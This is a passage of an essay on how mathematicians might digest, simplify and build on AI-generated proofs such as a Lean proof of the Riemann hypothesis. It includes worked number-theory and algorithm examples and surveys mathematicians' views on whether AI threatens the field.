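Digesting a proof means working out why it is true, simplifying it and connecting it with other mathematics. The mathematician David Manderscheid argues that the profession will move from solving problems to digesting the proofs that AI finds. Terence Tao had asked for a similar change in his July lecture in Philadelphia. According to McBurnett, Tao wanted mathematicians to put less weight on being first to solve a problem and more on "proof digestion". By this he meant explaining a result, refereeing and publishing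 it, and finally giving it "its right proof rather than its first proof."

Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT reached much the same view in *Mathematics of the Future* (October 2026). They argue that a language model can produce a decent result within an hour, so mathematicians shouldn't try to compete at producing theorems. Mathematicians could instead interpret AI results and fit them together, and use AI to repair and formalize the older literature.

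### What digesting involves

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a good example of what a reader can get from a proof besides its conclusion. The main idea is to build a number that no prime on a given list divides. Someone who has understood this can try it on other questions. For example, are there infinitely many primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7, 11 and 19 do? Take any finite list of such primes, multiply them together, multiply the result by 4 and subtract 1:

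$$N = 4\,p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k - 1.$$

No prime on the list divides $N$, and $N$ leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Since $N$ is odd, each of its prime factors leaves a remainder of 1 or 3. If every remainder were 1, the product would also leave 1, so at least one prime factor leaves a remainder of 3, and that prime is missing from the list. For the list 3 and 7, $N$ is 83, which is prime.

For primes that leave a remainder of 1, doubling the product, squaring it and then adding 1 works, because by an old theorem every prime factor of such a number leaves a remainder of 1. If the list contains only 5, this gives 101, which is prime. The more obvious change, adding 1 instead of subtracting it, doesn't work. For the same list it gives 21, which is 3 × 7, and both factors leave a remainder of 3.

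So a reader who understands Euclid's idea can generalize it, see where it fails and sometimes fix it, which they couldn't do if they knew only that Lean had accepted his theorem.

Shortening a proof can take much longer than finding it. The first proofs of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers, appeared in 1896 and were long and difficult. Donald Newman found a much simpler proof more than 80 years later, in 1980, and Don Zagier's 1997 account of it fits on four pages. A graduate student can now learn in about a week what only a few specialists could follow in 1896.

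Sometimes the most useful thing to come out of a proof is a definition. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis gives an example from his own career. He says he once had two unpublished papers. One introduced a new mathematical language, and the other used a definition from it as the "magic ingredient" in settling a classical conjecture about symmetry groups. He gave up the first paper to concentrate on the second, which permanently raised his standing. The language eventually went into a 700-page book by other routes. Bessis now calls the version of himself who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the much better mathematician who wrote the definitions.

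His story is a warning about AI proofs in particular. A model that searches for any proof Lean will accept can succeed without finding a good definition. If it does find one, somebody still has to notice it among what may be thousands of others.

In a LessWrong discussion of Bessis's essay *The fall of the theorem economy*, one contributor distinguishes three things: knowing an answer, understanding it, and building better ways to learn and understand answers. In the example under discussion, AI had achieved only the first, though the contributor thought the other two might follow soon. The contributor also thought that knowing the answer is sometimes enough, and would accept a provably correct cure for cancer if AI offered one for $5.

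A cure for cancer would be valuable even if nobody understood why it worked, but few theorems are like that. Emily Riehl told Science Friday that mathematicians would be unsatisfied with an oracle that told them whether theorems were true or false. Most of them want to know why.

### How long would it take to read the Riemann proof?

Reading the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof at five seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about 2,950 working days, or nearly 12 years.

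Luke Sernau has produced a version about 98% shorter, with about 300,000 lines, which would take only 52 days at the same speed. Alpöge had half expected this. "I bet most is unnecessary in the end," he wrote of his proof, according to Landymore.

A person can read a line of Lean in five seconds but usually can't understand it that quickly, so the table also gives the time at one minute a line, assuming 250 working days a year.

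| Version | Lines | At 5 seconds a line | At 1 minute a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's release | 17 million | 11.8 years | 142 years |
| Sernau's version | 300,000 | 52 days | 2.5 years |

At the slower speed, the original would take several working lives and the short version less time than a typical doctorate. A team could divide it up and finish within months, but each member would know only their own part, and they would still have to explain the parts to each other.

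However, the number of lines is a poor guide to how hard a proof is to understand. Some ways of shortening code do make it easier to follow, such as deleting unused lemmas, proving a repeated fact only once, or using a theorem from Mathlib instead of proving it again. But replacing ten explicit steps with a single tactic that makes Lean search for them hides part of the argument from the reader, while the kernel may have just as much to check. With Mathlib's definition of "even", for instance, the proof that two even numbers have an even sum shrinks to a reference to an existing theorem, `Even.add`, and that line doesn't explain why the sum is even.

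Mathematicians also don't usually read a long proof from start to finish. They start with the main theorem, find the few results it depends on most directly, and read the proof of one of these only when they can't see why it should be true. Lean makes this easier because it records exactly what each theorem uses, so a program can chart all the dependencies in the proof. If each result depends directly on ten others, the theorem and the two levels below it come to 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 statements. An expert could study these in a few days and, with luck, work out the proof's overall strategy.

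The Riemann proof may be harder to digest. Nobody arranged its lemmas for a human reader, and the decisive idea could be many levels down, in a lemma that looks like all the others around it. Alpöge can't simply explain the whole proof, since McBurnett quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." But his short note on the ideas gives readers somewhere to start.

People could also look for a new proof, and Riehl expects that they will. They would have two advantages over anyone who tried before November. They know that the hypothesis is true, so they needn't spend time looking for a counterexample. They also have hundreds of thousands of intermediate statements that Lean has confirmed, and can build on any of them even if they can't follow its proof.

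### Papers that people can read but not follow

Most of the proofs in OpenAI's October release are far shorter than the Riemann proof, and they come with papers in ordinary prose. The main obstacle to understanding them is bad writing. One of Melissa Lee's colleagues at Monash University, a senior mathematician, found one of these papers unintelligible even though it was about one of his favourite problems. In the passage from Lee's article that theHigherGeometer shared, he said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

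An editor can usually do that safely, because if the result is any good, the author has a strong reason to rewrite the paper and resubmit it. A language model has no career that depends on being understood, and OpenAI had hundreds of other papers to release. If the colleague wants to know how his favourite problem was solved, he may have to work it out from the bad paper himself.

How hard a proof is to digest depends a lot on the reader. Roman Sauer recognized his own favourite trick in two of OpenAI's solutions, so he understood the main idea almost at once. Someone from a neighbouring field might have read the same pages several times without noticing it. The partial Riemann result quickly attracted some of the best possible readers because it was one of the most famous in the release, but most of the other 371 problems won't attract such readers as quickly.

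### A successful case: 3SUM and shortest paths

The best example of digestion so far comes from theoretical computer science. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that two widely used assumptions about the speed of algorithms are false. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the proof, according to a note by Vassilevska Williams on the write-up. Their paper, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), is dated October 5.

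The first assumption is about a problem called 3SUM. Given a list of $n$ whole numbers, do any three of them add up to zero? Checking every possible triple takes about $n^3/6$ steps, but there is an easy way to do better. Sort the list, for example into

$$-9,\ -4,\ -1,\ 3,\ 6,\ 8.$$

We start with −9, so the other two numbers must add up to 9. The smallest and largest of the rest, −4 and 8, add up to 4, which is too small, so we replace −4 with the next number up. Now −1 + 8 = 7 is still too small, so we move up again to 3. Then 3 + 8 = 11 is too big, so we replace 8 with the next number down. This gives 3 + 6 = 9, and the answer is −9, 3 and 6.

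Each comparison rules out one number, so a pass through the list takes at most about $n$ steps. The worst case requires a pass for every starting number, for a total of about $n^2$ steps. Researchers had found slightly faster methods, but none that lowered the exponent. They came to assume that no method takes only about $n^{2-\delta}$ steps for any fixed $\delta$ above zero.

The other problem is all-pairs shortest paths, or APSP. The task is to find the shortest route between every pair of $n$ towns, given the lengths of the direct roads between them. The standard method goes through the towns one at a time. For each town, it checks every pair of other towns to see whether a route through that town is shorter than the best one found so far. If the direct road from A to C is 9 km long, but A to B is 4 km and B to C is 3 km, then going through B cuts the distance to 7 km. There are about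 $n^2$ pairs to check for each of $n$ towns, so the method takes about $n^3$ steps. Again, researchers assumed that nobody could lower the exponent.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams's paper lowers the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For 3SUM, the number of steps falls by a factor of

$$\frac{n^2}{n^{1.9992}} = n^{0.0008},$$

which for a million numbers is about 1.011. The new method therefore saves about 1% of the steps. For shortest paths among a million towns it saves about 0.7%. To cut the work for 3SUM in half, one would need a list of about $10^{376}$ numbers, and there are only around $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Even this assumes that a step of the new method takes no longer than a step of the old one, which is unlikely.

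The result is valuable for the idea behind it, partly because researchers had built so much on the two assumptions, and clearly not for practical tasks such as planning a delivery route. For example, the problem of deciding whether any three of $n$ points in the plane lie on a straight line is connected to 3SUM. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are different numbers, the points $(a, a^3)$, $(b, b^3)$ and $(c, c^3)$ lie on one line exactly when $a + b + c = 0$. The numbers −9, 3 and 6 sum to 0, and their points are (−9, −729), (3, 27) and (6, 216), where the slope from each to the next is 63.

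A fast method for finding three points on a line would therefore give a fast method for 3SUM. As long as researchers believed that 3SUM needs about $n^2$ steps, they could conclude that the line problem does too. They can no longer draw that conclusion. But the line problem may still need that many steps, because a fast method for 3SUM handles only points of the form $(a, a^3)$.

Researchers have used the two assumptions in this way for many problems, and they now have to ask whether the new idea can be adapted to each one. To answer that, they need to know what the new method does and which features of 3SUM it relies on, not just that the exponent is below 2. A simplified proof makes this easier to see.

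Someone may also improve the numbers, as Will Sawin did with OpenAI's unit distance construction. Multiplying two $n \times n$ tables of numbers took about $n^3$ steps until 1969, when Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81. Later researchers, including Alman and Vassilevska Williams, have brought it below 2.38. The 3SUM result may not improve in the same way, but people who understand the method have a much better chance of finding out.

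This case was close to ideal because the two authors are among the world's leading experts on this kind of algorithm and the result was important enough to be worth their time. It is good evidence that people can improve on an AI proof as well as confirm it, but much weaker evidence about what will happen to a less important result in a field with a dozen active researchers, all of them busy.

### Will AI do the digesting too?

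An AI that can find a proof may also be able to explain it, and then mathematicians will have no more of an advantage at digesting proofs than at solving problems. *Math after AI* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, says that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of writing exposition, posing problems or building theories is "bound to be disappointed."

That is probably right about what is possible in principle. Most people who said in 2025 that AI would never manage some part of mathematics now look mistaken. But the evidence suggests that AI mostly can't digest proofs without help yet.

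In November, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to pick out the key findings.

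Epoch AI's tasks provide only indirect evidence, because they weren't about digesting proofs. But much of digesting a proof is picking out what matters from a mass of correct material. A model that can't tell which finding in a report is important may well have the same trouble with the 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the Riemann proof.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This could be a serious problem for automating the whole process, because the obvious way to get a good explanation is to generate many and have a model choose the best. That only works if the model can judge explanations well.

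A more general reason to expect AI to improve faster at proving theorems than at explaining them is that no program can judge an explanation as reliably as a kernel checks a proof. One could test whether students who read an explanation can then prove a related theorem, but this is slow and expensive. A company could replace the students with a weaker AI model, which would be much quicker, but an explanation that helps a model might not help a person.

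AI will probably get very good at shortening a proof from 17 million lines to 300,000, and perhaps to far fewer, because the kernel can confirm that the shorter proof still proves the same statement and a program can count the lines. It is harder to train AI to choose which three of the remaining lemmas a lecturer should put on the board.

In the meantime, mathematicians use AI as an assistant. Najib Idrissi of Université Paris Cité asks models to explain unfamiliar mathematics and has finally begun to work through years of notes on things that looked interesting "for later". Idrissi writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that the models still need considerable supervision. When one produces a promising argument, Idrissi asks two or three others to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically. Their objections often save time. But Idrissi doesn't take their agreement to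 mean that the argument is correct, because the models' errors aren't independent.

Asking a model questions also seems a sensible way to digest a proof. A reader who is stuck on a lemma can ask for an example, a picture or a special case and get one in seconds, which a printed paper can't offer. When the proof is also in Lean, the reader can ask the model to formalize its explanation of a step and have Lean's kernel check it. This catches false explanations, but not true ones that miss the point.

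Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral fellow at the Indian Institute of Technology Dharwad, accepts that AI may take over much of the reviewing and explaining of mathematics, and asks who will then understand it. In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Sadhukhan imagines a high school student who uses AI to produce a paper worthy of a top journal but understands almost none of it. The paper might be valuable, but it wouldn't add to human understanding until somebody studied it.

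Sadhukhan thinks there must be people who understand mathematics well enough to follow arguments, see connections and teach others, and that each generation has to acquire this understanding again. If too few people do, the papers will still exist but nobody will be able to use them without help. Sadhukhan calls this a need for "offline" knowledge and gives two reasons. The first is that nobody can predict which idea will be useful, or to whom. The second is that if a powerful AI system ever became dangerous, people would need to reason about it without relying on AI for the answers.

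The second reason justifies keeping a good number of mathematically capable people, but not all of them would need to understand the latest theorem about exotic spheres. The first reason is more persuasive for research mathematics, and the 3SUM result is a good example. Its practical value today is about 1%, and any value it has later will come from people or AI systems applying the idea elsewhere. If AI systems become better than people at that too, the argument from usefulness gets weaker, and the remaining reason is that many people want to understand mathematics for its own sake.

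The word "digesting" covers both writing a good explanation of a proof and coming to understand it. AI may eventually take over the writing, but people will still have to understand the proof for themselves, just as a student with a good textbook still has to learn the subject, even if the book saves years. Sadhukhan's essay illustrates the difference. Sadhukhan discloses that ChatGPT helped to organize, draft and refine the text, but the experiences and worries in it are the author's own.

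Daniel Litt is optimistic about this, even though he expects AI to be better than people at most or all of mathematics soon. Litt (2026) argues in *A beginning for mathematics* that human understanding can keep deepening even as the production of interesting mathematics depends on it less and less. But he doesn't think this will happen by itself, and he considers it plausible that human understanding will stall while AI keeps producing mathematics if academic mathematics doesn't adapt.

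Digesting proofs has never earned mathematicians much credit, which is part of the difficulty. Bessis's career took off when he settled a conjecture, not when he wrote the definitions that made the proof possible, and a mathematician who spends a year making someone else's proof readable may have little to show a hiring committee. Etingof and Gerovitch suggest research labs in which people think through problems together and use AI carefully, checking what it produces. Such a lab could take on a proof like Sernau's, which at 300,000 lines is too long for most individuals. At a minute a line, it would take ten people about three months.

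## Are the AI results a gift to mathematics?

The AI results are a gift in the sense that they give people proofs nobody had been able to find. How much mathematics gains depends on whether enough people study them. William Benzon made the optimistic case on December 2 in an essay for the online magazine *3 Quarks Daily*. Others share his hope for different reasons.

Benzon's essay begins with unease at what AI is doing to mathematics. He took comfort from remarks by Ngô Bảo Châu, a Vietnamese mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2010. Benzon is not a professional mathematician, so he relies on Ngô for the most important question, whether mathematicians can benefit from these proofs. He has written for years about language, literature and computing, and that expertise is more relevant later in the essay, where he discusses how computers deal with chess and language.

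### Hard conjectures as a measure of understanding

On November 21, the day after Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Ngô argued that hard conjectures had been a good measure of progress because proving them required understanding. His own most famous result, the proof of the "fundamental lemma", is an example. Robert Langlands needed this technical statement for his plan to connect number theory with other areas of mathematics, and the lack of a proof held up parts of that plan for decades. Ngô proved it in 2008 by relating it to the Hitchin fibration, a geometric object that came from work on equations from physics. Mathematicians valued the new connection as well as the lemma.

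If an AI system can prove a conjecture without anyone understanding the proof, proving conjectures is no longer a reliable measure of understanding. Similarly, a high exam mark doesn't show that a student knows the subject if the student copied the answers. Ngô thinks mathematics is still worth learning, and he suggested that people now study AI's output as they would study a part of nature.

According to VnExpress' *GS Ngô Bảo Châu* (2026), Ngô told a meeting in Hanoi on November 27 that the Riemann proof astonished him because most earlier AI solutions had depended on advances made by people, while the Riemann hypothesis had seen no significant progress for 50 years. He compared the proof to the opening of a "giant library" for mathematicians to explore. If no human work pointed the way to the proof, it probably contains ideas that people don't have yet, which is a good reason to call it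 a gift. But it might instead combine known methods at enormous length, and nobody will know until they have explored it.

He also said that machines have no need to understand things, so asking meaningful questions remains a job for people. That doesn't follow, because an AI system might pose excellent questions without caring about the answers, just as a chess program wins without needing to. Ngô put the point better in VietNamNet's *Ngo Bao Chau* (2026), where he said that "we are the ones who know what we want to understand." No improvement in AI can make that false, because it concerns what people are curious about.

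### Studying a proof like a part of nature

Nature comes without an explanation, so scientists observe it and run experiments. Lean makes it easy to experiment on a proof too. The theorem below has one unnecessary assumption. As before, `IsEven n` means that $n$ is twice some natural number.

```lean
theorem even_times (m n : ℕ) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
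  exact ⟨a * n, by rw [ha, mul_assoc]⟩
```

The theorem is that the product of two even numbers is even, but the proof never uses `hn`, the assumption that $n$ is even. If a reader deletes that assumption, Lean still accepts the proof. The reader has then found a stronger theorem, that one even factor is enough to make the product even, as in 6 × 5 = 30.

If the reader deletes `hm` instead, the proof fails, because its first line uses `hm`. The theorem is still true without `hm`, since $n$ is even and a slightly different proof would work. So a failure shows only that this proof needs the assumption.

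A program could run the same experiment on thousands of lemmas in the Riemann proof and list the assumptions each one needs. The list would help people decide where to look, though it wouldn't explain the proof.

The comparison with nature is imperfect because every astronomer sees the same Jupiter, while a second run of the same model might produce a different proof of the same theorem. A reader with only one proof can't easily tell which features are essential and which are accidents of the search. A second proof helps, because an idea that appears in both is more likely to be essential. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, proved separately that VP and VNP are different, with different exponents in their bounds.

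Cutts says mathematicians have traditionally been "telescope and astronomer in one", because they found and checked results with their own minds. AI separates the two roles, and Cutts expects mathematics to look more like a natural science as a result. Astronomers can't see a distant galaxy without a telescope, so they test the telescope, accept the observation and then try to explain it. When only Lean has checked a proof, the kernels take the place of the telescope, and mathematicians would start with a fact and look for the reason it is true.

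Parts of mathematics have worked like this for a long time. Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer based their 1960s conjecture on computer calculations on elliptic curves, and number theorists have been trying to explain the pattern ever since. Now the "observation" can be a theorem about infinitely many cases, which makes it far more certain than anything a telescope can provide.

Cutts's comparison also suggests a test of whether someone has understood an AI proof. Scientists test an explanation by using it to predict something new. Similarly, a mathematician who thinks they have found the key idea in the Riemann proof can try it on a related problem that the proof doesn't cover. If it works there, they have learned something they could not have learned from Lean's check alone. This makes Cutts's case hopeful, but only if there are enough mathematicians to study what the AI systems produce.

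### Benzon on proof, chess and language

After Ngô, Benzon turns to the history of proof. The most relevant part began around 1900, when mathematicians tried to make proof mechanical. In 1899 David Hilbert published a set of axioms for Euclid's geometry. Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, cites a remark attributed to Hilbert that it must be possible to replace "point, line, plane" with "table, chair, beer glass".

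In geometry, for example, one axiom is that any two different points lie on exactly one line. It follows that two different lines never meet at more than one point. If they met at two, those two points would lie on two lines, which contradicts the axiom. If we replace "point" with "table" and "line" with "chair", the axiom becomes nonsense, but the argument is still valid because it doesn't depend on what the words mean. That is why a machine can check it. In Venkatesh's words, mathematics "suffered an anxiety attack" over its foundations and "responded by trying to mechanize itself."

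This step in Benzon's essay gives some support to the word "gift," because it shows that machine-checked proof grew out of mathematicians' own work, so they have less reason to see it as an intrusion. But Hilbert wanted to make human reasoning more secure, and his work sets no precedent for a theorem whose proof no one has read.

Benzon then contrasts chess with natural language as problems for a computer, as he did in an earlier working paper, *Computation, Chess and Language in Artificial Intelligence*. The paper describes chess as finite and governed by rules, which suits a program that searches through possible moves. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, so there are 400 positions after one move each. A program can list them, score them and search further. The rules also settle who has won.

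Language has no complete list of legal moves and no agreed way to win. Benzon (2024) pointed out that many words get their meaning from the physical world, which is large, complex and poorly defined for a computer. "Apple" is one such word. Other terms, such as "prime number", get their meaning from patterns of words and symbols. Neural networks, which learn patterns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules, have been much more successful with language than symbolic programs.

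Benzon thinks AI proofs combine both kinds of computing, which is a fair description of the proofs in Lean. In the proof that two even numbers $2a$ and $2b$ have an even sum, for example, a language model can guess from similar arguments that the sum is twice $a + b$, and the kernel then checks the guess by fixed rules. The description fits the October release less well, because most of its results came without a complete Lean proof and have to be checked by people.

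Chess and language are also closer than the contrast suggests. In 2017, the chess program AlphaZero already combined a neural network that judged positions with a search that looked ahead. Proof is harder to search than chess. A program could list every possible Lean proof in order of length and check each one. If a statement has a proof, the program will eventually find it, although this could take longer than the age of the universe. If it has none, the program will run forever, without ever establishing that no proof exists. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists. Mathematicians and AI systems therefore both need some sense of which steps are promising.

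The combination explains how AI proofs can be both inventive and reliable. Reliability matters to anyone who receives the proofs. But the explanation would hold equally well if Anthropic and OpenAI had kept every proof secret, so it doesn't show that mathematics benefits.

Benzon ends by pointing out that language can refer to itself. People use words to define other words, and mathematicians can prove theorems about proofs. A recent example is Breitner's con-leche, a proof checker with a computer-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, recalls that many readers of Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, himself included, expected self-reference to be the secret of intelligence. But nobody had to build it into today's models, which learned to talk about themselves, and about self-reference, as a by-product of training. Benzon's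 point is true and interesting, but it doesn't help his case, because language could refer to itself long before AI, and this ability no longer sets people apart from machines.

The word "gift" is also not quite right because it suggests that the giver made the thing and asks for nothing in return. In Xinhua's *Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era* (2026), Peter Sarnak of Princeton says that the machines use tools mathematicians developed, and can see further because they sit "on our shoulder". He also worries that only companies will have such machines, and asks, "Are they going to start selling them to us?" The proofs published so far are free, but later ones may not be.

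### Would it be better to leave some problems unsolved?

Some mathematicians want to keep AI away from certain problems, or ban AI-assisted mathematics altogether. András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, argues against this in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He admits that he too fears for his job, but he says the public supports mathematics to advance knowledge, not to give researchers a rewarding journey.

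He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks by using AI but refuse because they value the slow process of running experiments. He argues that mathematicians who want to reserve problems for people face a dilemma. Either the problems have no value for the public, in which case it is hard to say why the public should pay for work on them, or they do have value and keeping AI away delays the benefit. He believes they have value, and mentions that several areas of mathematics have contributed to cancer research.

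The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that a problem may be valuable mostly for what people learn while working on it. In the nineteenth century Ernst Kummer developed a new theory of factorization partly through work on Fermat's Last Theorem. His theory is now basic to number theory, while the theorem has few uses. If a machine had produced an unreadable proof of the theorem in 1840, Kummer's theory might have come later. This is close to Ngô's point that conjectures were useful because people had to understand something to prove them.

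Juhász has a partial answer. He is defending proofs that people can check and read, because others can then study and generalize their techniques. Many of the October papers roughly fit this description, however badly written they are. The Riemann proof, which Alpöge released four weeks after Juhász's essay, doesn't fit it, because the public has so far received something much closer to the bare answer.

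Juhász compares opponents of AI to a coachman who, threatened by the first cars, insists that the real purpose of travel is to enjoy the scenery. The comparison works if the goal of mathematics is to find true theorems. It fails if the goal is for people to understand those theorems, because an unreadable proof doesn't help them do that.

He also doesn't accept that a field loses its direction when someone solves its main problem. He says most solved problems "open new doors". That has often been true, but invariant theory faded after Hilbert solved its central problems. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as progress. In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, Kasirzadeh (2026), a philosopher and mathematician at the DeepMind Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes two models. In the "checklist model", mathematics advances by solving a list of major problems. In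 the "generative encounter model", progress is open-ended and depends partly on human purposes. The year's results are obviously progress under the first model, but under the second we can't tell until we see what people do with them.

Juhász is still right about bans. A mathematician who wants to work on a problem without AI can do so, and can ignore an AI proof after it appears. Reserving the problem for humans would deny the proof to everyone who wants to read it.

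### A broader role for AI

Juhász thinks mainly about AI systems that solve problems. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026), Jeremy Avigad, a professor of mathematics and philosophy at Carnegie Mellon, considers that too narrow. He is uncomfortable with reducing "AI for mathematics" to asking AI to prove theorems. He thinks that AI's success at this has hidden a broader vision of what it can do for mathematicians.

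He takes their sense of loss seriously. He says that most mathematicians chose the subject because they enjoy thinking, and that they treasure the moments in the shower or the coffee queue when they get lost in a problem. It is hard to find the motivation for this when ChatGPT can answer in seconds.

His optimism comes partly from history. In 1888 Richard Dedekind described the natural numbers by axioms, such as that there is a first number and that each number has a next one. He showed that any two systems satisfying all the axioms have the same structure. For example, the even numbers 2, 4, 6, ..., where adding 2 gives the next one, match up one to one with 1, 2, 3, .... So for Dedekind it didn't matter what numbers really are. This was a new style of mathematics, and leading mathematicians in Berlin preferred explicit calculation.

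The resentment lasted a long time. In 1964 the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel wrote that a modern textbook by Serge Lang had made Siegel's own work unintelligible. He compared Lang to a pig in a beautiful garden, and feared that "senseless abstraction" would kill mathematics before the end of the century. That did not happen, and Lang's style is now normal.

Siegel's mistake shows that a great mathematician can find a change unbearable and be wrong about where it leads. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Lang understood his own book and could teach from it, and students who found it difficult could ask him questions. Abstract methods spread because people learned to think with them, but nobody has yet done this with the full Riemann proof.

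But Avigad's hope has an advantage over the others because it doesn't depend on anyone reading that proof. AI can be useful to a mathematician who never looks at a machine-made theorem. Idrissi, for example, uses it to learn unfamiliar mathematics. If mathematicians find enough uses like this, AI will have helped mathematics even if nobody reads the October papers.

### Do unread results keep their value?

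Benzon, Ngô, Cutts and Juhász all assume that a result keeps its value however long it takes someone to study it. In one sense they are obviously right, since a theorem stays true. Kurt Heegner's work is also a good example of an ignored proof that turned out to matter. In 1952 Heegner, who worked outside academic mathematics, published a proof that exactly nine number systems of a certain type have unique factorization into primes. Specialists believed it had a serious gap. Heegner died in 1965. Harold Stark published an accepted proof in 1967, and he and others then reexamined Heegner's and found it essentially correct. Heegner's methods led to "Heegner points", now a standard tool for studying elliptic curves.

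Heegner's paper was still valuable after 15 years, but experts examined it properly only after someone else had solved the problem. Lean could have helped him, because a computer check would have removed the main reason for ignoring his paper. An AI proof that Lean has accepted has an advantage over Heegner's in this respect.

An AI proof gives mathematicians a worse starting point if nobody has extracted an argument from it. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) argues that a proof has traditionally been both a "certificate" that a theorem is true and a "demonstration" of why. By his account, OpenAI delivered only the certificate for its Navier–Stokes result, because the result came with 616,000 lines of Lean that no person had read in full. Gamburd thinks a result should count as mathematics only once a person understands it and can explain it to someone else. In *Fundamental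 Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) similarly calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work and says its real product is human understanding.

De Toffoli and Duede go further and call the Riemann proof an "empty triumph", according to the title of their essay. "Empty" seems too strong for something that people may yet learn from. But turning the certificate into a demonstration is a lot of work. VnExpress' *Trò đùa của nhà nghiên cứu Anthropic gây phẫn nộ* (2026) reports that Alpöge found polishing the proof harder than expected and accepted criticism of how it was organized. Scott Armstrong of Sorbonne University warned that asking AI to translate a Lean argument into ordinary language could make it ten times longer. (Even the length of the existing prose draft is uncertain. Landymore gives it as 60,000 pages, but VnExpress connects that number with an earlier joke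 by Alpöge about a Yang–Mills project.)

The most serious objection to the optimists is that too few people may have the time or the motive for this work. Suppose AI companies publish 372 results every three months, or about 1,500 a year, and mathematicians properly study 150 of those, or a tenth. After ten years, more than 13,000 results would be waiting. That number overstates the loss, because mathematicians would choose the most important results first. But an ordinary result would then be more likely to stay unread than to be discovered late, as Heegner's was.

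Bessis shows how the motive can disappear. He thought of his best theorem just before his last invited conference talk, after he had left academia to start a company. He added it as a remark at the bottom of the final slide and never wrote out the proof, hoping that a young mathematician would develop it. He now thinks this was stupid, because his announcement "had killed the incentive for anyone to write it up." This is only one case, but the incentive may be even weaker with AI results. Bessis left the proof for someone else to publish, but when an AI company has published a complete Lean proof, whoever explains it can't claim to have proved the theorem.

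People also have a sensible reason to wait. Luke Sernau soon produced a version of the Riemann proof that was 98% shorter, so anyone who had started on the original would have wasted much of their effort. Next year's models may produce an even shorter version, perhaps with a decent explanation, but nobody will study the current one if everyone waits for something better.

Famous results are much less likely to suffer from this. When the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the Riemann proof at Cambridge, the audience "nearly burst the lecture theatre", according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Terence Tao had posted an explanation of the Jacobian counterexample by July 21, within days of the result. Attending an hour's lecture is much quicker than digesting a proof, which can take months, but people are clearly curious about the best-known problems.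 The optimists' assumption is reasonable for these problems but doubtful for most other results.

Mathematicians can influence the motive, since they decide what to admire. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the Princeton computer scientist Braverman (2026) objects to the question "What will happen to mathematics?" because it treats researchers as spectators. Braverman would rather they ask what they want to happen. They could choose the few dozen AI results they most want to understand, and give as much credit for explaining one as they once gave for proving such a result. They would have to accept that most of the others will remain unread.

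## Does AI threaten mathematics as a field?

AI probably won't end mathematics, but there are early signs that it is damaging some habits the field depends on, such as talking openly about unfinished research. There is much less evidence that progress is slowing.

Neil Saunders sees a greater danger. In a December 1 article for Mapping Ignorance, he writes that many people will remember 2026 as the year when mathematics "had an identity crisis". He says the October release in particular shocked the profession because of its scale.

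He quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, who studies phase transitions, such as when a heated magnet suddenly loses its magnetism. Duminil-Copin said the October release "annihilated my field of research" and warned that it could "dismantle" mathematics as a discipline.

Annihilating one field of research is very different from dismantling mathematics. Subfields have died before, as invariant theory did after Hilbert, and the people in them moved on to other questions. But moving is harder when AI is solving problems everywhere at once. By Damon Binder's count, AI solved about 32% of the 300 most-discussed open problems in little more than six months. If that continued, a problem that is open today would have only about a one in five chance of still being open in two years:

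$$0.68^4 \approx 21\%.$$

The rate may well fall once AI has solved the problems within its reach, but nobody can say in advance which problems those are.

De Toffoli and Duede don't count the AI results as proofs, so they think the headlines about a threat to mathematics are mistaken. But the field could be threatened even if they are right about what counts as a proof, because a student choosing a subject or a government deciding what to fund may not care whether a Lean file meets a philosophical definition of proof.

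In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, asked its president, Paul Nurse, to declare an AI "emergency". Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, doubts that the conference that followed was what they had in mind. The mathematician Ben Green opened it by saying there could be a golden age but that "much of what we value is under threat", according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026). More than 750 people watched online. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) includes a bleaker forecast: "If we don't adapt, there's just no more math in 50 years."

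People who talk about a threat to mathematics may mean different things. Some fear that results will pile up without anyone using them. Others fear that universities will go on rewarding theorems after they have become easy to produce, or that AI companies will decide what mathematics is for.

### Could progress stall even if AI is superhuman?

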